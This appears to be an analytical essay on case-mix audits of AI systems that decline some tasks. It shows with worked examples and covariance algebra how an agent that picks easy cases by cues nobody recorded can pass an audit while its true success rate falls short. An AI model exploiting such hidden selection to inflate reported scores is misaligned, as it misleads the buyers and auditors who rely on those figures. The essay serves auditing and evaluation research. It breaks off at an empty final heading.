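# Selection on features an auditor cannot observe but an AI system can

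## What a case-mix audit compares and what it assumes

A case-mix audit checks a success rate that covers only part of the work. An AI system receives cases, such as repair tickets or medical images, attempts some and declines the rest, and its owner reports how often the attempts succeeded. A high rate may mean that the system is good at the work or that it declined the hard cases. To find out which, an auditor compares the attempted cases with all the cases on recorded features, such as length or type, and recalculates the success rate as if the attempted cases had the same mix of those features as the full set. The method can fail because a modern system reads the entire case and may choose by something that nobody recorded.

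Case-mix audits borrow their method from health services, which have long needed to compare hospitals that admit different kinds of patient, because a hospital with many frail patients will record more deaths than its neighbour even if the care is equally good. The make-up of a hospital's patients is its case-mix. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) used 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals and a model that distinguished more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics. An auditor of an AI system uses the same arithmetic, but compares the cases that one system attempted with all the cases that came in, rather than comparing one hospital with another.

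### The attempted rate and the full-set rate

Suppose a company tries out a coding agent, an AI system that edits software by itself, on 1,000 repair tickets, half of them short and half long. The agent may decline any ticket. It attempts 300 short tickets and fixes 270, and it attempts 300 long tickets and fixes 225. In total, it fixes 495 of the 600 tickets it attempts, or 82.5%. The company, as the buyer, requires a fix rate of 75% across all tickets.

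The full input, Z, is everything the agent reads about a ticket, including the report and the code repository behind it. The recorded covariates, X, are the features the auditor has coded for every ticket. Here X is only whether the ticket is short or long. Anyone who has Z can work out X, but not the reverse.

The attempt rate, p, is the share of cases that the system attempts, which is 60% in the trial. The attempted success rate is successes divided by attempts, which is 82.5% in the trial. The full-set success rate is the rate the system would have achieved had it attempted every case, and the selection gain is the attempted success rate minus the full-set success rate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a paper on question answering, defines coverage as (C + E)/N and selective risk as E/(C + E), where C is the number of correct answers, E is the number of errors, and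 N is the number of questions. Coverage is the attempt rate, and selective risk is one minus the attempted success rate. Selective risk is undefined for a system that declines every question.

The full-set success rate depends on what would have happened on the 400 declined tickets, which the trial does not show. A rate of 495 out of 1,000, or 49.5%, counts every declined ticket as a failure, though the agent might have fixed many of them.

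Since the full-set success rate is an average over attempted and declined cases, weighted by their numbers, a little algebra gives

selection gain = (1 − p) × (attempted success rate − success rate the declined cases would have had).

The gain is zero if the system attempts every case, or if the declined cases would have gone as well as the attempted ones. It grows as the system declines more cases and as it gets better at identifying the ones it would fail.

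*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the sizes involved, using a repair agent at Google. Before the agent attempts a bug, a language model reads the bug's title and description and estimates the chance of a successful repair. The agent skips the bug if the estimate is below one half. The researchers had already run the agent 20 times on each of 174 human-reported bugs, so they knew that its full-set success rate was 11.29% for a single attempt. The same agent had a success rate of 21.05% on the 39 bugs that the filter let through. The attempt rate was therefore 22% and the selection gain nearly 10 percentage points. By the formula above, the success rate on the declined bugs was between 8% and 9%. When the researchers also discarded doubtful patches after the repair, without changing the agent, their strictest setting left 12 bugs and a success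 rate of 53%.

### Why declining is often right

None of this counts against the Google filter. Cambronero and colleagues introduced it because a developer has to review each patch, and unlikely patches waste time and erode trust in the tool. They also report the unfiltered 11.29% beside the filtered figures, so readers can tell them apart.

The case for declining is even stronger when a wrong answer does harm. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that "errors are worse than abstentions", and compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. Most users would reasonably prefer the newer model. Its success rate on the questions it attempted is about 46%, against 24% for the older one. Read as measures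 of knowledge, these rates would suggest that the newer model knew nearly twice as much, but the two models got almost the same number of questions right. Neither the success rate nor the number of right answers shows how the newer model would have done on the questions it declined.

The value of declining a question depends on how heavily errors are penalized. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) rescored 2024 results for eight models on the same test, subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer and nothing for a declined question. o1-preview came first when the penalty equaled the reward for a right answer. When the penalty was doubled, o1-preview dropped to fifth and the leader was Claude 3 Sonnet, which had declined 75% of the questions. A system that declined every question would have beaten all eight models under either penalty.

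Sometimes both rates are useful, for different purposes. In a trial in Dominica, *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* found that an AI system caught 77.5% of the diabetic eye disease when patients with ungradable photographs were included, and 80.4% when they were excluded. A human grader, not the system, judged which photographs were ungradable. The higher figure probably better reflects how the algorithm performs on usable images. A screening programme still has to count the patients with ungradable photographs, who will need to see an ophthalmologist and may have a cataract or corneal disease that made their photographs ungradable.

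Reading 82.5% as the rate on all 1,000 tickets is a mistake. An agent does nothing wrong by declining tickets, and neither does an owner who reports 82.5% as the rate on attempted tickets.

### The audit, step by step

The buyer's auditor must first code the covariates for every ticket, both declined and attempted. Each combination of covariate values makes a stratum. *Incidence of adverse perinatal outcomes in highly vulnerable pregnant women*, for instance, groups women by age band, number of previous births and ethnicity together. The covariates also need to be related to success, or adjusting for them won't help. For coding agents, the type of task is a good candidate. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a code repository) that agents submitted on GitHub. The projects merged 71% of them overall, but 84% of those for documentation and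 55% of those meant to improve performance.

With length coded, the trial looks like this:

| Tickets | All | Attempted | Attempt rate | Fixed | Success among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 500 | 300 | 60% | 270 | 90% |
| Long | 500 | 300 | 60% | 225 | 75% |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 495 | 82.5% |

The auditor now compares attempt rates across the strata. The agent attempted 60% of the long tickets and 60% of the short ones. It therefore did not avoid the long tickets, although they are harder for it and an agent trying to score well might avoid them.

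The auditor then compares the mix of attempted tickets with the mix of all tickets. Half of the 600 attempted tickets are short, as are half of all 1,000. These shares must match when the attempt rates are equal, because a stratum's share of the attempted cases is its share of all cases multiplied by its own attempt rate and divided by the overall attempt rate. The Google study does show a difference in mix. Cambronero and colleagues found that the reports their filter accepted averaged 1,239 characters, against 772 for those it declined, and contained more words that looked like names from the code (5.28 against 3.03). An auditor who had recorded length would have seen that the filter favoured long reports.

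Comparisons between coding agents have begun to use strata too. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests from five agents, with task types labelled by a language model. The mix of tasks differed considerably between agents. Fixes made up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's requests, while new features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's. Overall, projects accepted 77.9% of the requests from OpenAI Codex and 61.6% of those from Devin, but on testing tasks the order reversed, with 64.7% for Devin and 59.6% for Codex. The study compares agents within each task type but does not calculate a reweighted total. It includes only existing pull requests, so it has no record of jobs that an agent turned down, and it does not control for factors such as users' expertise. An auditor with the full list of tickets can see the jobs turned down, but may be no better able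 to control for the other factors, since some influences on success will still be missing from X.

The last step is to reweight the score to the full mix, which health statisticians call direct standardisation. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* explains it with men aged 60 to 64 who have pneumonia. If 2% of them die at a given hospital, and the reference population contains 100 such men, the hospital's rate implies two deaths there; adding up the expected deaths over all the subcategories gives the total for the reference population. For the tickets, the auditor multiplies the success rate in each stratum by that stratum's share of all tickets and adds the results:

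0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 75% = 82.5%.

Reweighting does not change the figure, because the attempted tickets already had the right mix. The agent passes the audit, and luck is unlikely to explain the result. With 300 attempts in each stratum, the standard error of the reweighted rate is about 1.5 percentage points, and the rate is 7.5 points above the buyer's 75%.

The audit does reject some agents. A second agent attempts 400 of the short tickets and fixes 360, and attempts 200 of the long ones and fixes 100. It fixes 460 of the 600 tickets it attempts, or 76.7%, and a buyer who looked only at that rate would accept it. The auditor finds that the agent attempted 80% of the short tickets and 40% of the long ones, so two-thirds of its attempts were on short tickets. Its success rates were 90% on short tickets and 50% on long ones, and weighting these equally gives 70%. The agent fails the audit because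 its rate was high enough only when short tickets were overrepresented.

### What the reweighted figure rests on

Reweighting fills in the missing outcomes by assigning each declined short ticket the success rate of the attempted short tickets, and likewise for the long ones. This requires some attempted tickets of each length, and it assumes that the declined tickets would have succeeded at the same rate as attempted tickets of the same length.

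The audit requires overlap, also called positivity, which means that every kind of case has some chance of being attempted. An agent that refused all long tickets would violate this condition and leave the auditor with no success rate for long tickets to put into the sum. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes deterministic violations, where a combination is impossible (nobody born without a uterus can have a hysterectomy), from stochastic ones, where a possible combination happens to be rare or absent in the data. A fixed rule against long tickets creates a deterministic violation. If an agent happened to receive two tickets in an obscure programming language and declined both, the violation may be stochastic.

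An auditor can check much of this by looking for strata with few or no attempts. The usual fix is to drop those strata, but the resulting figure then covers only the kinds of ticket the agent attempts, and the buyer asked about all of them. Finer strata make the problem worse. With thousands of combinations, as in the hospital data Nicholl and colleagues used, some cells are likely to be nearly empty. Nicholl and colleagues note that direct standardisation with large and complex models has been called "practically impossible". Their method instead groups patients by predicted risk, which leaves far fewer cells to fill.

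Whether the borrowed rate fits depends on the other assumption, called missing at random: attempted and declined cases with the same recorded covariates would succeed equally often. An agent that took tickets in a random order and stopped when its computing budget ran out would satisfy this assumption. Under it, the agent would have succeeded on 90% of the 200 declined short tickets and 75% of the 200 declined long ones, so the full-set success rate is 82.5% and the selection gain is zero.

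The name "missing at random" misleads people because it suggests that the system declines cases purely by chance. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, call that stronger condition missing completely at random, and illustrate the difference with blood pressure. Doctors measure it less often in young, healthy people, who tend to have low blood pressure, so patients with no reading differ systematically from the rest. But if age and heart disease account for the whole difference, then among people of the same age and heart health, those with and without a reading will have similar blood pressure, and an analyst can adjust for those two factors. The second agent may be in the same position. It avoided long tickets, but if length was the only feature that guided its choices, 70% is the right answer.

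Bhaskaran and Smeeth also describe how the assumption fails. A doctor can see that a patient is overweight, and is more likely to weigh that patient as a result. Because the database does not record what the doctor saw, two patients may be identical in every recorded respect and still differ both in weight and in their chance of having a weight on file. The AI system's position is somewhat like the doctor's, and the auditor's is like the analyst's, because the system can see Z when it chooses, while the auditor adjusts for X.

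Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, prove that scores are missing at random whenever the test data are independent of the training data, but their proof holds the full input, Z, fixed. A classifier has no access to the right answer, so among cases with identical Z, whether it declines is unrelated to whether it would be correct. This guarantee does not extend to tickets that share only a length.

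Recording more covariates brings X closer to Z and makes the assumption easier to believe, but it also thins the strata and worsens overlap. The assumption still can't be tested. Bhaskaran and Smeeth call it "fundamentally untestable", because it concerns values that nobody has observed. In the trial, the agent declined 200 short and 200 long tickets. To test the assumption, the buyer would need to know how many of each the agent would have fixed, and nobody has run them.

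## How a system can favour easy cases and still pass the audit

Suppose that half of the short tickets and half of the long ones contain a log that lets a programmer reproduce the bug. The agent reads the log, since it is part of the full input, Z. The auditor recorded only each ticket's length, so the log is an unrecorded cue. On short tickets, the agent's chance of success is 95% with a log and 65% without one. On long tickets, it is 85% with a log and 25% without one.

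The agent attempts all 500 tickets that have a log. It then attempts the others in order of arrival until its computing budget runs out, which adds 50 short tickets and 50 long ones.

| Tickets | Number | Chance of success | Attempted | Expected fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with log | 250 | 95% | 250 | 237.5 |
| Short, no log | 250 | 65% | 50 | 32.5 |
| Long, with log | 250 | 85% | 250 | 212.5 |
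| Long, no log | 250 | 25% | 50 | 12.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67.5% | 600 | 495 |

The agent is expected to fix 270 short tickets and 225 long ones, exactly the counts the auditor saw. But its success rate on the full set is only 67.5%, and the selection gain is 15 percentage points. The buyer wanted 75% and has accepted an agent that falls 7.5 points short.

The error comes entirely from the 400 declined tickets. The reweighted estimate included 180 fixes among the declined short tickets and 150 among the declined long ones. None of those tickets has a log, so the agent would have fixed only about 130 and 50. The estimate was therefore too high by 150 fixes in 1,000 tickets, or 15 percentage points.

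The tickets the agent attempted had the same mix of lengths as the full set because logs are equally common in short and long tickets. The agent did not need to consider length to produce this match.

The audit also ranks the two agents in the wrong order. It puts the second agent, which avoided long tickets, 12.5 points behind the first, but the second is slightly better if its reweighted 70% is right.

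### The selection gain as a covariance

The same calculation works for any system and any cue. Let s(Z) be the chance that the system succeeds on a case with full input Z. Let A be 1 if the system attempts the case and 0 if it declines. Write E for an average over all cases, so E[A] is the attempt rate, p, and E[s] is the full-set success rate.

Declined cases contribute no successes, so the system produces E[sA] successes per case received, and its attempted success rate is E[sA]/p. This step uses the proof by Choe and colleagues that scores are missing at random given Z. Then

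selection gain = E[sA]/p − E[s] = (E[sA] − E[s]E[A])/p = Cov(s, A)/p.

The covariance Cov(s, A) is the average of sA minus the product of the averages of s and A. It is positive when the system tends to attempt cases where it is more likely to succeed. In the ticket trial, E[sA] is 0.495 and E[s]E[A] is 0.675 × 0.6 = 0.405, so the covariance is 0.09. Dividing by E[A], which is 0.6, gives 0.15.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived this formula for surveys, with whether a person responds in place of the attempt and their answer in place of success. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it needs no assumption about why people respond.

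To see how much of the gain an audit can find, split the covariance with the law of total covariance, a standard result in probability:

Cov(s, A) = Cov(E[s | X], E[A | X]) + E[Cov(s, A | X)].

The first term on the right is the covariance across strata between the average chance of success, E[s | X], and the attempt rate, E[A | X]. It is positive if the system attempts a larger share of cases in strata where the average chance of success is higher. The second term is the average covariance within strata, and it is positive if, among cases that look identical to the auditor, the system attempts the ones with better chances.

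An auditor can check for the first part by counting attempts, because it requires attempt rates to differ between strata. The auditor cannot detect the second part from those counts. In the trial, both attempt rates are 60%, so the first part is zero and the whole gain comes from hidden selection. The covariance is 0.54 − 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.06 among short tickets and 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.12 among long ones, for an average of 0.09. Hidden selection raised the success rate by 10 percentage points on short tickets and 20 on long ones.

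By contrast, if the second agent selected cases by length alone, its 6.7-point gain lies entirely between strata, so reweighting removes all of it.

When an agent selects in both ways at once, reweighting is less reliable than the split might suggest. It removes the between-strata term, but leaves an error equal to the average over strata of Cov(s, A | X) divided by the stratum's attempt rate, so a given amount of hidden selection adds more error where the attempt rate is low. Suppose the first agent had spent its last 100 attempts on short tickets only. It would have fixed 515 of 600 tickets, or 85.8%. The auditor would notice that it attempted 70% of the short tickets but only 50% of the long ones, and would reweight. The corrected figure would be 85.7%, while the full-set success rate would still be 67.5%. Reweighting removes the 2.1 points that came from favouring short tickets, but it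 adds about 2 points back by giving more weight to the long tickets, where hidden selection was stronger.

The same failure occurs in real election polls. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined a survey of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. For each adult drawn from census data, the pollster had picked the most similar available person from a panel, based on traits such as gender and race. The sample therefore resembled the adult population on the recorded traits, much as the attempted tickets resembled the full set on length, but it still understated Donald Trump's vote across the states. Even among respondents whose votes public records later confirmed, the typical error in his share was 12 percentage points, compared with 7 for Kamala Harris. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*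 (2021) extends Meng's formula to weighted surveys, where weights also help only as far as they reduce the correlation between whether people respond and what they would answer.

A larger trial would not have helped the buyer. With ten times as many tickets, the standard error of the reweighted rate would fall from 1.5 points to about half a point, but the rate would still be 15 points too high. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." He measures the damage by finding the size of a simple random sample with the same typical error. For Trump's share in Texas, Chooi estimates that 4,222 respondents were equivalent to a random sample of 19 people. By the same measure, the agent's 600 attempts are about as informative as ten tickets drawn at random.

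### How large the hidden gain can be

If the attempt rates are equal across strata, there is a ceiling on the gain. A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. The attempt indicator is either 0 or 1 with mean p, so its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Call the standard deviation of s within a stratum σ. The covariance in that stratum is then at most σ√(p(1 − p)). Averaging over the strata and dividing by p gives

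selection gain ≤ (mean σ within strata) × √((1 − p)/p).

Among short tickets, the chances of 95% and 65% are each 15 points from their mean, so σ is 15 points. Among long tickets, σ is 30 points. The mean of the two σ values is 22.5 points, and multiplying it by the square root of 0.4/0.6, which is 0.816, gives a ceiling of 18.4 points. The agent's actual gain was 15 points.

The attempt rate alone is useful to the auditor here. An agent that attempted 90% of the same tickets could raise its success rate by at most 7.5 points through its choice of tickets. At low attempt rates the formula is less informative, and can even give a maximum gain that would push the success rate above 100%.

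An agent reaches the ceiling only if its choices correlate perfectly with its chances in every stratum. This requires s to take just two values in each stratum, and the agent to attempt every case at the higher value and none at the lower. If the agent had stopped after the 500 tickets with logs, it would have fixed 90% of them, a gain of 22.5 points, which is exactly the ceiling at an attempt rate of 50%. The extra 100 tickets, which had no logs, reduced the gain. Since only half the tickets have logs, no agent that attempts 60% of each stratum could have gained more than 15 points, so the ceiling of 18.4 is somewhat loose.

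Meng describes a more extreme case, in which people answer a poll if and only if they intend to vote for Trump. An equivalent AI system would know in advance which cases it will get right and attempt only those. Among real respondents, the correlation between responding and voting for Trump is far weaker. Chooi estimates it at −0.003 after allowing for turnout. Such a small correlation matters in a poll because p, the share of voters the survey reached, was well under a thousandth, which makes √((1 − p)/p) about 40 to 70. For an agent that attempts 60% of its tickets, the same factor is below 1, so only a strong correlation can cause a large error. In the ticket trial, the correlation is about 0.8 within each stratum, because the agent's choices depend mostly on the log.

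The ceiling would be more useful if auditors knew σ, but they rarely do. The agent fixed 90% of the short tickets it attempted. If it had a 90% chance of fixing each one, σ among those tickets is zero. If it was certain to fix 90% of them and certain to fail on the rest, σ is 30 points. One run per ticket can't distinguish these cases. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance of a model's scores into data variance, which arises because some questions are harder than others, and prediction variance, which arises because the model answers the same question differently on different runs. The auditor needs the data variance, whose square root is σ, but one pass or fail per ticket reveals only the total. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same split and notes that the data variance is a fixed property of the population of questions, so changing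 the testing procedure won't reduce it.

Repeated runs can separate the two. Auditors of AI systems have an advantage here over those who study hospitals because, as Wang observes, a model can answer the same question many times, whereas nobody can undo a medical treatment and try again. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test that requires reasoning and the use of tools. GAIA sorts its questions into three levels by the number of steps and tools they need, a covariate an auditor might record. On the 26 questions in the hardest level, GPT-5 with web search was right 44.2% of the time, and differences between questions accounted for 62.9% of the variance in its results. The total variance at that success rate is 0.442 × 0.558, or about 0.247, so the standard deviation of s within this one level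 is roughly √(0.629 × 0.247) = 0.39, or 39 percentage points. If the agent had attempted only half of these questions, the most it could have gained by selecting them would also have been about 39 points.

That figure is rough because there were so few questions, and it applies to only one agent. On the same level, the older GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time, and differences between questions made up only 30.4% of the variance. The same arithmetic gives a standard deviation of about 14 points. An auditor therefore cannot safely apply one system's σ to another.

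Rerunning only the attempted tickets doesn't solve the problem either, because selection has narrowed the spread among them. In the trial, the standard deviation of s among attempted tickets is about 11 points for short tickets and 22 for long ones, rather than 15 and 30. If the agent had attempted only tickets with logs, the gain would have reached its ceiling, but the auditor would have found no spread in repeated runs, because all attempted tickets of a given length would have had the same chance of success. To measure σ properly, the auditor would have to run each declined ticket many times. But running each one once would already give a good estimate of the full-set success rate, and the auditor would no longer need the ceiling.

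### What one more covariate removes

The obvious response is to record more features. If the auditor had recorded whether each ticket had a log, as well as its length, there would be four strata. The auditor would then see that the agent attempted every ticket with a log but only 20% of those without one. Weighting the four success rates (95%, 65%, 85% and 25%) equally would give the correct overall rate of 67.5%.

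By the law of total covariance, a new covariate splits the hidden covariance within each existing stratum into a part between the new, finer strata, which becomes visible, and a part within them, which stays hidden. The visible part is zero unless, among tickets of the same length, the new covariate is related on average both to the agent's chance of success and to whether the agent attempts the ticket. Suppose the auditor codes the programming language, and logs are equally common in every language. Some languages may be much harder for the agent, but it attempts 60% of the tickets in each, so the reweighted figure stays at 82.5% and the hidden gain stays at 15 points. The auditor can still lower the ceiling on the gain, because some of the variation in difficulty now lies between strata. A covariate that partly tracks whether a ticket has a log would expose only part of the selection.

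*Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference* (Imai, King and Stuart, 2008) similarly divides the error from an unrepresentative sample in medical studies into a part due to observed characteristics and a part due to unobserved ones. It assumes for simplicity that the effects of the two kinds add together and do not interact. One of its examples is a trial of breast cancer treatments whose 237 participants had to be willing and able to travel to the National Institutes of Health. Researchers could in principle record how these women differed from other patients in income or severity of disease, but would find it much harder to record the psychological conditions that made some women willing to take part. Weighting can remove the observed part of the error, but the paper lists its effect on the unobserved part as "of indeterminate size and direction",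 since the two sets of characteristics may be related.

Adding a covariate can make the estimate worse. Suppose there are 1,000 tickets of equal length, half urgent and half ordinary, and half of each kind have logs. On ordinary tickets, the agent succeeds 90% of the time with a log and 50% without. Urgent tickets are harder, and it succeeds on 70% of them with a log and 30% without. Its success rate over the full set is 60%. Because users want urgent work done first, the agent attempts 400 urgent tickets and only 200 ordinary ones, starting with those that have logs. On average, it will fix 220 of the urgent tickets and 180 of the ordinary ones. Its success rate on attempted tickets is then 66.7%, which overstates the full-set rate by 6.7 percentage points.

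After recording urgency, the auditor finds a success rate of 55% on urgent tickets and 90% on ordinary ones. Weighting them equally gives 72.5%, which nearly doubles the error to 12.5 points. The agent's preference for urgent tickets was lowering its score while its preference for logs was raising it, and the auditor has corrected only the first. This isn't a reason to record less, since in many cases the recorded and unrecorded features will bias the score in the same direction. But an auditor who adds a covariate and gets a different figure cannot assume that the new figure is more accurate.

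How much adding covariates helps an auditor depends on how well the auditor knows what the selection was based on. *Comment* (2007), a response to a paper on survey weighting, calls not knowing this, in a way, the most difficult problem with weights. Whoever draws a sample should at least know which variables affected the selection, but the person who analyses the data may not. In a case-mix audit, the system being audited draws the sample, and its developer may be no better than the auditor at listing the cues it used.

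### Why no intent is needed

The covariance within a stratum is positive if the system's chance of attempting a case rises with its chance of succeeding at it. The derivation assumes no motive, so this holds whether or not the system, or anyone else, is considering the reported score.

The coding agent could easily behave this way for good reasons, without it or its developer having thought about the audit. Its developer may have told it to reproduce a bug before fixing it, which is ordinary advice for programmers. The agent can do this easily for tickets with a log but not for many of the others, so it spends most of its effort on tickets with logs.

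A confidence threshold has the same effect. Choe and colleagues compared two versions of an image classifier that sorted pictures into 100 classes. Each version declined a picture when the probability it assigned to its best guess fell below a cut-off. They differed only in this cut-off, which developers routinely adjust to avoid errors. It was 0.8 in one version and 0.5 in the other. The stricter version attempted 20 percentage points fewer of the pictures and scored 0.06 higher on those it attempted, on a scale that rewards accurate probabilities. Both versions had the same score on the full set because the underlying classifier was the same.

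The threshold responds to whatever in the picture makes the classifier confident, and an auditor who had recorded only a few features, such as brightness, would have missed most of that. Experiments are needed to find out how often current AI systems choose cases by cues of this kind. A rule can also favour hard cases. An agent that left trivial tickets to a simple script would have a negative selection gain, and an audit that had not recorded which tickets were trivial would underrate the agent.

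## Evidence that AI systems choose by cues nobody recorded

Hidden selection requires an AI system to detect something in a case that the auditor did not record, and to decline cases partly because of it. Developers may also strengthen this tendency by rewarding it in training. These three claims need separate evidence. There is good evidence that models detect unrecorded cues. The evidence that they decline cases based on their own estimated chance of success comes mostly from question answering, where the effect on the success rate can be small. In training experiments, some models learned to select carefully and others declined nearly everything.

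### Perceiving what people do not code

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained standard image models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, which human experts cannot do. On X-rays the models scored between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers checked whether body mass index, breast density or the mix of diseases could explain the result, but each predicted race only slightly better than guessing.

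An auditor could not have recorded this cue by asking a radiologist to look at the images. A hospital may have race on file anyway, but if a model can detect race in an image and a radiologist cannot, the image may well contain other cues that only the model can use. However, the study does not show selection, because the researchers trained the models specifically to find race and the models could not decline an image.

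More recent work on language models shows that an obvious covariate can reveal little about difficulty. *FINEXAM-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 10,198 practice questions for two finance qualifications, which candidates take in five stages, and sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard by how well the models did. An auditor would naturally record the exam stage, but it was only weakly associated with difficulty (0.174 on a scale from 0 to 1). The best model answered 85% of all questions correctly, and no model got more than 35% of the hard ones. All 17 models failed on the same 188 questions, and 47 of those contained everything needed for an answer, so missing charts or tables cannot explain the failures on those 47. Stratifying by exam stage would therefore leave a wide spread of difficulty within each stratum, and a system could still select questions by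 difficulty there. These models answered every question, so the study does not show whether they would have selected in this way.

### Declining by expected success

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models decline to answer based on their own expected success. The researchers took 1,000 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test and added four possible answers to each. They ran the experiment in four phases, and the main results are for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

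In the first phase GPT-4o had to pick an answer, and it was right 63.7% of the time. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its chosen answer, then used a separate set of questions to rescale these probabilities to match its actual accuracy. This gave them a measure of confidence that being allowed to decline could not have influenced.

The second phase used the same questions but added a fifth option, to decline. GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it declined. Each 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

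Other features of the questions might have explained the pattern, so the researchers compared confidence with three alternatives:

- difficulty, measured as GPT-4o's own success rate over 20 runs with the options in varying order;
- a retrieval score, measuring how closely Wikipedia summaries matched the question;
- text embeddings, which convert a question into numbers that reflect its topic and phrasing.

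Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these. The difficulty score added almost nothing once confidence was in the model, even though it is a better covariate than most auditors will have. The test of topic and phrasing was weaker because it used only ten components of the embeddings, which held 23% of the variation. Even with confidence included, most of the variation in declining remained unexplained.

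Although GPT-4o declined more than half the questions, its accuracy on those it answered rose only to 69.1%, a selection gain of 5.4 percentage points. If its answers had stayed the same between phases, it would have been right on roughly 60% of the questions it declined, but this is approximate because its preferred answer changed on 18% of the questions. In the terms of the ticket trial, the covariance between success and attempting was about 0.024, compared with 0.09 for the coding agent. A strict cut-off on confidence would have selected much better, since on the calibration questions a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 90% of the time. GPT-4o applied its cut-off loosely, often answering at low confidence and declining at high confidence. The prompt may also have contributed. It included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, and the phrase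 "better to be safe than sorry".

To test whether confidence affects declining or merely correlates with it, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B in the third phase, an open model from Google whose internal activations they could change. They averaged the activations on 25 questions where the model was confident and on 25 where it was not, using only questions it had answered correctly, and took the difference. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. Gemma declined 28.2% of these when its activations were left unchanged. Shifting the activations towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and shifting them towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% as the share answered rose from 33.5% to 93%.

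This is good evidence that an internal state controls whether the model declines to answer, but that state may not be purely confidence in the answer. The researchers chose their confident and unconfident questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the difference they added may partly represent a readiness to decline. Using a statistical breakdown, they attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from declining to answering, and 26% to a change in how the model acts on a given level of confidence.

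In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, and its earlier confidence affected its decisions about as much as the threshold. But it was much more cautious than the instruction required. At a confidence of 80%, it declined half the time when the threshold was about 46%. Gemma rarely declined at most thresholds until the researchers reworded the prompt.

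Confidence also predicted declining in the other two models analyzed, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The share of questions declined in the second phase ranged from 27% to 82% across the four models. The researchers left out a fifth, Llama 70B, because it declined only 4%. In the four analyzed models, declining also depended separately on the confidence the model stated when asked, which was a poorer guide to whether the answer was right. A model that relies on stated confidence will make some choices unrelated to its real chance of being right, which lowers the selection gain.

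The models in these experiments answered multiple-choice questions, and mostly had to do so immediately, without written reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether models that reason at length decline questions in the same way. An agent that explores a code repository before deciding can learn far more about its chances of success than GPT-4o could here, so its gain might be larger.

### What abstention rewards pay for

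Developers can also train a model to decline. A common scheme pays 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −λ for an error, where λ is a penalty the developer chooses. If the model has a chance q of being right, answering earns on average

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

This is positive when q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 therefore makes answering worthwhile above a 50% chance, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

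Suppose the developer of the coding agent used this scheme with λ = 3, which matches the buyer's requirement of 75%. The best policy would be to attempt every ticket that has a log and decline the rest, which would bring the selection gain to its ceiling of 22.5 points. The case-mix audit would not detect a problem. Because the reward depends only on success, it encourages the agent to use every cue that predicts success, whether or not it is recorded.

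There is still a good case for rewarding models for declining to answer. If training rewards only correct answers, a guess never scores lower than declining, so the model learns to guess. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, give the example of a medical question that bears on a patient's safety, where a confident wrong answer is worse than none. Some questions also have no right answer, and a model that declines them is not avoiding hard work. AbstentionBench, the test they used, includes questions that have false premises, leave out necessary information, or have no known answer.

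Pan and colleagues also show that a model can learn to decline without losing accuracy. Their method has the model attempt each training question several times, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the training signal for declining, where p̂ is the share of correct attempts. Declining gets a bonus of 1 if every attempt failed and a penalty of 1 if every attempt succeeded. Compared with the plain scheme at λ = 1, the method declined more appropriately on 17 of the benchmark's 31 subsets, while accuracy was almost unchanged (72.6% against 72.7%). Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be chance. The design still shows that training can tie declining directly to success on the individual question, a link that hidden selection depends on.

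### What the training produces

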